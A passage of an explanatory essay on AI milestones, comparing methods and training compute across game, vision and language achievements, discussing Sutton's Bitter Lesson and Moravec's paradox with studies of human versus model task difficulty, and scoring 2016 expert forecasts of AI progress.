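| By 1979 | Telling neurosis from psychosis | 29 psychologists | Fixed formula | No | – |
| 1979 | Prescribing for meningitis | Average specialist | Hand-written rules | No | – |
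| 1997 | Chess | World champion | Game-tree search | No | – |
| 1997 | Othello | World champion | Game-tree search, learned weights | No | – |
| 2007 | Draughts | Everyone, by proof | Game-tree search, database | No | – |
| 2015 | Limit poker, two players | Everyone, by calculation | Self-play | No | – |
| 2015 | Labelling photographs | One trained person | Supervised learning | Yes, texture | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
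| 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol | Supervised learning, self-play, search | In later Go programs | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2017 | No-limit poker, two players | Four leading professionals | Self-play | No | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2018 | Finding answers in a text | Online workers | Supervised learning | Yes, every text had an answer | – |
| 2019 | Dota 2, restricted | World champions | Self-play | Yes, some teams won repeatedly | 6.7 × 10²² |
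| 2019 | No-limit poker, six players | 13 professionals | Self-play | No | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | 99.8% of ranked players | Supervised learning, self-play | No | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 2021 | Eight language tasks | Online workers | Supervised learning | Suspected | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 2023 | Drone racing | Three champions | Practice in simulation | No | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2024 | Graduate science questions | PhDs | Language model | No | – |
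| 2025 | University programming contest | Best student team | Language model | No | – |
| 2026 | Half-marathon | World record holder | Robot design and control | No | – |
| 2026 | Table tennis | Professional women it played | Practice in simulation | No | – |
| 2026 | Persuasion | Debate champions, canvassers | Language model | No | – |
| 2026 | Settling open mathematical problems | Mathematicians, given the same time | Language model | No | – |

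All six milestones before 2010 came from formulas, hand-written rules or game-tree search. Of the 16 since then, 15 came from programs that learned from examples or practice. The exception is the half-marathon, where much of the robots' gain came from the design of their bodies.

The methods didn't steadily become more complicated, though. The oldest in the table, the weighted sum, is simple on almost every measure. It is short, needs no computer and works for many kinds of prediction. MYCIN and Deep Blue relied on more hand-written knowledge, but self-play and supervised learning later reduced it. The game programs handled a narrower range of tasks, and language models then widened it. Only computing power grew over the whole period, though unevenly.

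The early milestones also show no sign of depending on shortcuts. The five milestones with a known or suspected weakness all date from 2015 to 2021, and three of them are tests with fixed items. A chess or draughts champion, by contrast, looks for the program's weaknesses during the match. In draughts and limit poker, a proof or a calculation rules out any serious weakness. The seven milestones since 2023 have no known or suspected weakness either, but this is weaker evidence because few people have had time to look for problems.

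The counts depend heavily on which cases are included. Formulas clearly beat professionals in 64 of the 136 studies that Grove and his colleagues combined. If each of those had its own row, formulas would outnumber all the other methods together. Adding arithmetic, sorting and looking up records, which machines have done better than people for decades, would also make the early successes look simpler. Simple programs may still be surpassing people at new tasks, but people don't announce those advances as milestones in AI. The shift from hand-written to learned knowledge is a safer conclusion than the counts, because it also appears within single games.

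### What the computing estimates add

Most developers don't report how much computing they used, so Epoch AI often works it out from the hardware. It multiplies the number of processors by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the processors reached, which is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. In one of its examples, an OpenAI image program trained for 2,500 processor-days. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% use, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

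The eight estimates of training computation in the table don't rise with time. The drone racer Swift, from 2023, used the least, and AlphaStar, from 2019, used about two million times as much. Swift's training took about as many operations as that of a small language program from 2010 in the same database. Enough computing power to train Swift was therefore available well before machines beat champion drone pilots in 2023. Researchers probably first needed better training methods, an accurate simulator and computers light enough to fly.

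The computing used for training has clearly risen over longer periods. TD-Gammon's training in 1992 took 1.8 × 10¹³ operations, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4's took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 400 million times as many as Swift's in the same year. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the computing used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. But they found no consistent trend among game-playing systems, of which they had only 13. They also excluded five systems that used unusually little computing for their time, often from newer areas such as poker. Excluding them makes sense for studying a trend, but it removes the cases that would show a milestone reached with little computing.

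The individual figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Some revisions have been larger. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put two later versions of AlphaGo above 10²³ operations, but Epoch AI's more recent figures for them are at least 150 times lower. Developers' own reports can change too. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that DeepMind reported 21 million training games for Go in its first AlphaZero paper and 140 million in its second.

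The earliest milestones did come from the simplest methods, if simplicity is measured by computing power. This was almost inevitable because every method had to run on the machines of its time, so the order gives little evidence about which tasks are easy.

### The first program to win and its successors

The first program to beat people at a task was often more complicated than later ones. Deep Blue used hand-written features, and AlphaZero later played better chess without them. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero also seems to have needed less computing, 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations compared with AlphaGo's 1.9 × 10²¹, although a difference of that size could come from errors in the estimates.

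In poker, Pluribus used about 8,300 times less computing than Libratus had two years earlier, even though it played against five opponents instead of one. Even if the estimates for both programs were wrong by a factor of 30, in the directions that narrow the gap most, Pluribus would still have used about nine times less. In Dota 2, OpenAI later retrained its program from scratch with about a fifth of the original computing.

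Mathematics followed the same pattern in that later systems had a wider range and needed less hand-written help, but they probably didn't use less computing. Google DeepMind's silver-medal olympiad result in 2024 took two specialised programs and people to translate the problems into the formal language Lean. The general language models that reached gold a year later needed neither, but training them almost certainly took more computing, since they also had to learn everything else they can do. Draughts is a clearer exception, because Chinook kept the same method and added a larger database.

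This pattern is unsurprising because the first team to attempt a milestone doesn't know what will be enough, so it uses every aid it can find, including expert advice, human examples and special hardware. Once a program has won, other researchers can remove these aids one at a time and see which were necessary.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which can use ever more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He reasons that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers treat the amount available to them as fixed because a research project lasts only a few years. The obvious way to improve a program is then to add what people know about the task. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains later run out, and the added knowledge makes the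 program harder to combine with methods that could use more computing. Sutton thinks search and learning are the only two kinds of method that can use computing without limit.

He supports this with four examples. In chess, search beat programs that tried to imitate human understanding, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers gave up hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes once neural networks could learn their own.

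If Sutton is right, complicated methods full of human knowledge come first and simpler ones replace them, which is the reverse of the popular claim. The successors of Deep Blue and AlphaGo fit this pattern well, as does Logistello, with its learned weights. Deep Blue fits less well. Sutton presents it as a victory for a "simpler, search-based approach", and it was simpler than the chess programs he has in mind, but it contained more hand-written knowledge than almost any other program in the table.

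Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and people still choose the structure of each new network. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision programs keep, so the two disagree mainly about how much it matters. Brooks also pointed out that learning needs enormous data sets and that the fall in computing costs was slowing.

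His point about costs is a good one, but the computing used for training kept growing. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, multiplies computing by 32 in a decade. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, which would multiply it by 2.7 million in a decade. Sutton gives cheaper computing as the ultimate reason for his lesson, but Epoch AI finds that most of the increase since 2010 came from higher spending, which could stop rising before computing stops getting cheaper.

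Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He argued that self-play gives a game program as many examples as it needs, but where examples are scarce, a program needs some human knowledge to fill the gaps. The economist Brad DeLong makes a related point in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025). He accepts that computing and general methods keep winning, but asks how wide a range of problems this applies to.

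Robotics is a natural place to look for that limit, because good simulations and demonstrations are hard to produce. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, a general language model, outscored the best specialised robot policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. This supports Sutton's view in an area where his critics had good reason to expect the opposite, though the evidence would be stronger if the test had used real objects.

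One weakness in his argument is that it sets no deadline, so if hand-built knowledge is still ahead at some task, a supporter can say that not enough time has passed. Also, in all four of his histories, general methods had already won or were clearly winning. The histories show that this has happened repeatedly in important fields, but not how often researchers tried a general method with more computing and made no progress.

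### Whether simplicity is a judgement made afterwards

Before any program could beat the best players, many people thought chess required general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in their first match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

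Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, saw this kind of reaction as part of a recurring pattern: once a machine can do a task, people stop treating it as evidence of intelligence. Hofstadter's book popularised a shorter version, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had been defining intelligence, as whatever machines haven't done yet. His wording is more pointed because it implies that people have less intelligence after every milestone.

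Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle. Someone proposes a test that no mechanical procedure seems able to pass, and someone else writes a program that passes it. People can see how the program works, so they conclude that the test never required intelligence and propose a new one.

People who change their minds in this way aren't necessarily being unfair. *The AI Progress Paradox* (Am I Stronger Yet?) points out that the only chess players anyone had known were people, who could also do many other things. It was reasonable to guess that these abilities came together, and Deep Blue was good evidence that they don't. Hofstadter gave up his claim about what chess requires when the facts went against it. The complaint is fairer when someone moves from saying "this task doesn't require general intelligence" to saying "the machine didn't really do it".

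Hindsight can make a task seem simple, but it doesn't change how simple a method is on the four measures. Game-tree search was as short and as general in the 1950s as it was in 1997. The 1997 result showed that search was enough for chess, given fast chips and a great deal of expert help. People could not have learned this from the method alone, because much the same method failed at Go for decades. Calling chess a simple task because search solved it therefore relies on knowing the result. A list of milestones encourages this mistake because it includes the tasks where a method worked and omits those where it failed.

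Hindsight can also make a method seem simpler than it was. Calling Deep Blue "just search" leaves out all of its hand-written chess knowledge. It is less clear that people will describe recent programs this way. Nobody can point to the few steps by which a language model solves a problem, and even specialists couldn't follow OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture when it came out. If the cycle depends on people understanding how a program works, it should be weaker for such results.

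The hindsight complaint is easy to confuse with the discovery of a shortcut, because both lead people to say that the machine didn't have the ability after all, but an experiment can distinguish them. When Niven and Kao removed the misleading cues from a test of arguments, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing, whereas calling Deep Blue "just search" doesn't change how well it played.

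## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines

AI researchers noticed decades ago that programs did well at some things adults find difficult and badly at things any toddler can do. The best-known version of this observation is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is now the name for the general claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse.

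*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation. He says the parts of the brain that control sensing and movement hold a billion years of experience of the world, and people use them so well that the work looks easy. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought it isn't especially difficult in itself, and only seems so because people have had too little time to get good at it.

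If he was right, anyone could guess which tasks machines will master next by asking which are hardest for people. For example, machines would master scientific research before they mastered folding clothes.

### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this explanation but thinks the age of a skill can't be the only factor. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

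Erdil starts with how much information evolution can pass on. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or two bits, which makes 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to specify the connections. It can only carry things like the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

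Erdil then compares how much computation and data brains and machines use to learn. He estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, while GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Language models also train on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. If machines use at least as much computation and more data but still do worse at some tasks, the brain must have better ways of learning those tasks.

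Evolution should have produced such methods only for skills that are old and that greatly increased the number of surviving descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when others are bad at it. Mathematics and programming are new and have never affected survival much.

The last step in Erdil's argument is that the old skills feel easy because evolution has brought almost everyone to a similar level at them, and people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. He therefore predicts that machines will take over a task sooner if the best people far outperform the typical person after the same amount of training. He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels, composing music and parts of management to come early, and car repair,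 plumbing and surgery to come later.

A reader objected that people also differ enormously at physical skills, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another replied that gymnastics is not an old skill, whereas walking and running are. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an untrained 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, only 4.5 times as long.

That reply creates a problem for Erdil. If running is an old skill at which people differ little, machines should have mastered it late, but a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, a month before AI produced its first historically significant proof. The robots succeeded partly because engineers gave them bodies suited to running and little else, so they didn't need to match the brain's way of learning to move. Erdil's prediction fits housework better, where the same body has to handle many different objects.

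### Scoring occupations by the theory

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) turned Erdil's argument into scores for jobs. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, breaks more than 900 occupations into over 19,000 tasks. Schaal had three language models score each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how far the task depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, and whether the brain has better methods for it than machines do.

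An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counted twice. If an occupation has one core task that averages 1.5 on the four factors and one minor task that averages 0.6, it scores (2 × 1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 1.2.

Management, engineering and science ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Among individual jobs, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers, power-line repairers and quarry workers near the bottom. Pharmacy technicians also scored high, but the three models' scores differed more for them than for any other job.

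This applies Moravec's paradox rather than testing it, because the theory determined what the models were asked to score. Schaal reports a correlation of 0.72 between the new index and an earlier one that rated how much time GPT-4 could save on each task. The earlier index also consists of judgements, by people and by GPT-4, so the agreement doesn't show that either index is right about what machines will do. As Schaal acknowledges, the instructions may also have influenced the scores, since they gave software debugging as an example of a task with plenty of data. The new index is negatively correlated with three indices from before language models, which suggests that such rankings depend heavily on what AI can do when people make them.

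### What the record leaves out

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on normaltech.ai, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. The essay argues that AI researchers who find the paradox convincing are thinking only of tasks that interest them.

Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines. Programmers automate thousands of such tasks without publicising them. Predicting hit songs, forecasting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, so there is little progress to report. If people ignore these two groups, they are left with tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which fit the paradox.

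The effect can be large. In the numbers below, the first column covers 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four groups. The second column leaves out 90 tasks from each of the two dull groups, which are the tasks that are hard for both people and machines and the tasks that are easy for both. The third column covers a set of tasks that mostly fall in the dull groups, and the fourth leaves out 90% of the dull tasks from that set.

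| | Even spread | Even spread, filtered | Mostly agreeing | Mostly agreeing, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 100 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard for both | 100 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.82 | 0.50 | −0.54 |

In the second column, the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) ÷ (110 × 110), or −0.82. The last two columns are a bigger problem for the paradox, because they show that a filtered record could seem to confirm it even if the opposite were true.

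The filter has to be severe to do this. Leaving out only half of each dull group from the even spread gives a correlation of −0.33. The objection shows that a list of famous successes and failures can't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is zero or positive. Lists of milestones are especially poor evidence because they seldom include tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

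The essay also questions the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in the 1970s worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which supporters of the paradox say is hard for machines. If reasoning depends on older abilities, it may not be a separate skill that machines can acquire first. Supporters also used to cite computer vision as a hard problem, but stopped when neural networks improved sharply around 2012.

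### Whether open-ended reasoning is unsolved

The essay claims that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved". This is out of date for mathematics, where an internal OpenAI model settled hundreds of open problems in October 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Mathematics might not count as open-ended, since programs such as Lean can check proofs. But AI systems also did well in October's First Proof test, in which people marked the proofs, and they have outdone debate champions at persuasion.

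The claim is better supported for deciding which research is worth doing, since experts still judge AI safety proposals better than models do. Two models also fell far short when Epoch AI asked them to match a human-devised training method they hadn't seen. None of these results concerns law.

Proving theorems and choosing research projects are both abstract and recent in evolutionary terms, so Moravec's reason can't explain why machines are so far ahead of people at the first and behind at the second. The essay suggests that machines may be held back where they can't get quick, accurate feedback on millions of attempts. That explains this difference much better, but not machines' success at persuasion.

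### Measurements on the same tasks

Several groups of researchers have since compared people and machines on the same tasks. Two of the groups report Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if people and machines find the tasks hard in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Moravec's paradox implies a negative correlation. The formula is 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If five tasks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in difficulty for people and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 for machines, D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

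*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models at sorting texts into categories, ranking documents by relevance and judging how similar two sentences are. Some tasks appeared in several languages, which made 19 combinations of task and language. Human and model scores across these combinations had a correlation of 0.52, so the models tended to do well where people did. With only 19 points, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.8. The human participants were three of the researchers, and each task had between 20 and 50 items.

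Some of the measured difficulty may have come from the answer key. In a separate comparison with programs that turn text into numbers, people scored 49.2% at grouping scientific papers by subject, while the best program scored 84.6%. But the two people agreed no more than chance would predict, because many papers belong to several subjects. The programs may only have been better at reproducing the labels, so the scores don't show that the task was hard for people and easy for machines.

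The people in *HUME* were adults, but *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes. All 22 models tested could read both pictures and text. Across the six tasks, the models' accuracy was positively correlated with the children's, and more so for the more capable models. Even the best models agreed less with the children than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. The main exceptions were vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where all of them were close to guessing.

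*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 46 kinds of question about what other people see, know, want or feel. It measured difficulty for people by how often two annotators chose the same answer. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy was roughly in line with that agreement. But on questions about what another person can perceive, the annotators always agreed, while the models averaged below 30%, with a typical accuracy of about 20%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models seem to have chosen particular wrong answers more often than chance.

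Some models also did worse on questions that children master early. GPT-5.1 got 96% right on hidden emotions, which children learn to recognise late, but 62% on whether someone who has seen something knows about it. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of Moravec's paradox. The result is suggestive, but they give no correlation, and agreement between graduate students measures how clear a question is more than how hard it is. Most of the exceptions were also new kinds of question that the researchers had added to make the test harder.

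Economists use dull tasks to measure how hard people are willing to work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models as pictures, with 20 attempts each.

| Task | Average accuracy | 
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a table | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
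| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a grid | 27.2% |
| Filling in a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that economists consider addition demanding, while counting zeros takes little thought. This fits the paradox, but Sudoku, which takes people some reasoning, was the hardest task for the models. No people did the tasks, so this comparison gives no correlation between human and machine difficulty either. The models were also limited to two minutes and about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for their reasoning and answer together, which may have hurt them most on Sudoku.

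Performance also depends on which machine attempts the task, which these averages don't show. Choosing the best model for each task raised the average over all eight to 93.1%, with 85% on both Sudoku and counting zeros. A one-line program would count the zeros perfectly if it received the grid as text, and Tan and colleagues cite specialised networks that can solve mental rotation. A correlation between human and machine difficulty doesn't account for the fact that a task that is hard for a general model may be trivial for another kind of machine.

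### Code and the time people need

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) examines one kind of task: predicting what a short program will output. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students had worked on 20 programs, each in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with a scrambled order of execution, and one with both meaningless names and a scrambled order.

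For four models trained to reason step by step, the correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47. For three others it was between 0.02 and 0.10, too low to distinguish from zero. A high correlation did not mean that a model was skilled, since Phi-4 Mini had the highest but got no more than 6% of the answers right on any version, while the students got between 31% and 40%. All seven models were small, and none was newer than July 2025, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

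The closest agreement between human and machine difficulty comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that models mostly failed the tasks that took people longest. Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours, and timed more than 800 attempts by people. The logarithm of the time people needed explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success, a correlation of about −0.9.

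A task can take a long time without being difficult if it consists of many easy steps, though a model may fail at any of them. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of real software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. This makes sense if a model, like a contractor, is new to the code.

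Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people just as long.

### Errors on easy questions

Machines can be unreliable on tasks people find easy, even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are positively correlated. A model that gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones does worse on the questions people find harder, but still fails one easy question in ten. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that were easier for people were also easier for several families of models. But even after being made larger and trained to follow instructions, the models weren't reliable enough for users to depend on their answers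 at any level of difficulty.

IBM's *Large(r) language models* reports that the questions covered addition, vocabulary, geography and science, and that newer models had improved on the harder ones but still made mistakes on easy ones. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar examples from models they had not been able to include, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, so the collection doesn't show how common such errors were. Newer models make fewer of these errors, but in 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed a school arithmetic problem.

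In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says a main concern is the mismatch between where people expect a model to fail and where it does. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem may reasonably stop checking its answers to easy ones.

### What people infer from one success

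Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about what a language model can do. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

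For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, because they saw no connection between the two questions. When they did revise, wrong answers had more effect than right ones. For example, seeing a model get a simple question about colour wrong would probably change people's estimates for a hard chemistry question, but seeing it answer correctly probably would not.

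These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions on each of the three subjects. A user who realises that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it just those 100 questions and get 100 right answers. A user who sees the second model do advanced calculus may trust it with all 300 and get 100 wrong answers. It would be sensible to expect a person who can do advanced calculus to know basic calculus too, since hardly anyone learns one without the other.

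To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained a program to predict people's estimates and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its successes and failures matched what people would expect. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. The two swapped places for a user who needed to be 99% sure, with Alpaca scoring 0.392 and GPT-4 0.379.

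Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The direction of the result is plausible, but the effect is tiny. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong. The scores imply that this confidence averaged a little over 60% for both models and was only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4. That difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and could easily be chance. The more secure finding is that people were far too confident about the wrong answers of every model tested.

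### Agreement within and between kinds of task

The positive correlations are compatible with Moravec's claim, because none of these studies included a physical task. He contrasted reasoning with perception and movement. Within each kind, problems that are harder for people could also be harder for machines, even if all the reasoning tasks were easier for machines than all the movement tasks.

Suppose there are six tasks, three of each kind, ranked from 1 for the easiest to 6 for the hardest.

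| Task | Rank for people | Rank for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy movement | 1 | 4 |
| Medium movement | 2 | 5 |
| Hard movement | 3 | 6 |
| Easy reasoning | 4 | 1 |
| Medium reasoning | 5 | 2 |
| Hard reasoning | 6 | 3 |

Within each kind, the tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, so the correlation is 1. Over all six tasks it is −0.54. Comparing a typical reasoning task with a typical movement would therefore show the paradox, but testing only reasoning would not.

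The available measurements don't show that difficulty for people and machines matches more closely within a kind of task, though. Only Tan and colleagues compared difficulty both between and within tasks using the same people. The order of difficulty of their six tasks was fairly similar for children and models, but the order of questions within a task was only weakly similar. The children were relatively better at addition than at fractions, whereas the models had most trouble counting objects in pictures. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models.

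The correlation between human and machine difficulty may depend more on the range of difficulty tested than on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues' longest task took people about 100,000 times as long as their shortest. Over such a range, almost any two measures of difficulty will agree. A correlation of 0.9 over a wide range would fall to about 0.46 among tasks whose difficulty varied only a quarter as much, if the relationship were otherwise the same. That is close to the highest correlation for the programs that Le and colleagues tested, which were all under 15 lines long. The gap between the two studies' correlations therefore need not mean that the models in one were more like people than those in the other.

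The exceptions mostly involve perception. Models did badly at rotating shapes, counting zeros and working out what another person can see, which all involve space or the details of a picture. Moravec would have predicted this, although the questions in *CogToM* described scenes in words, so they tested reasoning about perception rather than eyesight.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair test of Moravec's paradox would start from a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind. O*NET is the best candidate, because its tasks come from job descriptions and range from law to quarrying. Researchers could draw a few hundred tasks at random, time people doing them and have the best machines attempt the same ones. Schaal used the O*NET list but relied on language models' answers about the tasks instead of measuring how people and machines performed.

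Even this list has gaps that would affect the answer. It leaves out unpaid work, such as doing one's own laundry. It also leaves out many tasks that machines took over long ago, and tasks that neither people nor machines can do, because nobody is paid to do them now. The normaltech.ai essay criticizes omissions similar to these last two.

There is also no natural way to count tasks. Recognising animals could be one task or a thousand, and a researcher who divides perception into many tasks and reasoning into few will get a different correlation from one who does the opposite. Weighting each task by the hours people spend on it would at least settle the count for paid work, but the correlation would then describe the work people do now, and could change as they gave up the tasks machines had learned.

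## How dated predictions of milestones have fared

Nobody has drawn such a sample yet, so there is no measured ranking of which tasks are hardest for machines. But since 2016 AI researchers have repeatedly estimated when machines would master a fixed list of tasks, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the estimates with what happened.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their forecasts of when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible for AI. Each task went to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents.

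A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any lab wanted to. A task that nobody has attempted could therefore already be feasible, which makes it hard to prove that a predicted date was too early.

Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two kinds of answer should agree, but the second implied later dates. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, respondents asked for years typically gave a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked for probabilities typically gave 27.5%.

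The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Different analyses of the 2016 answers about AI writing a bestselling novel have produced medians of 2046, 2049 and 2059. The 2016 dates below all come from the first kind of question, and each is the year by which the typical respondent thought the milestone had an even chance of being reached.

AI Impacts repeated the survey twice, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain.

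| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Where they had published | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Two conferences | 32 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same two | 32 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Those two, three other conferences and a journal | 39 |

The 2023 round added tasks such as building a payment website from scratch, and its organisers offered each respondent $50, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Every round kept the original 32 tasks, including those that machines had already mastered.

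### Scoring the 2016 predictions

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the first survey, Levermore (2023) scored its predictions. Since a lab might still need a year to do a task that was already feasible, he used the researchers' predictions for five and a half years ahead. He counted a task as done if a program had publicly done it by the time he wrote. He judged that machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought any number from 7 to 15 was defensible. He estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9.

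Forecasters can get the total right without knowing which tasks will come first, so Levermore tested the individual predictions with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if machines mastered the task and 0 if they didn't. If machines master a task, a prediction of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a prediction of 10% scores 0.81. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

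Levermore rounded every prediction to 10%, 50% or 90%, mostly downwards, because only those probabilities had dates attached. With this rounding, his table of tasks gives the following sums.

| Chance given | Tasks | Met | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

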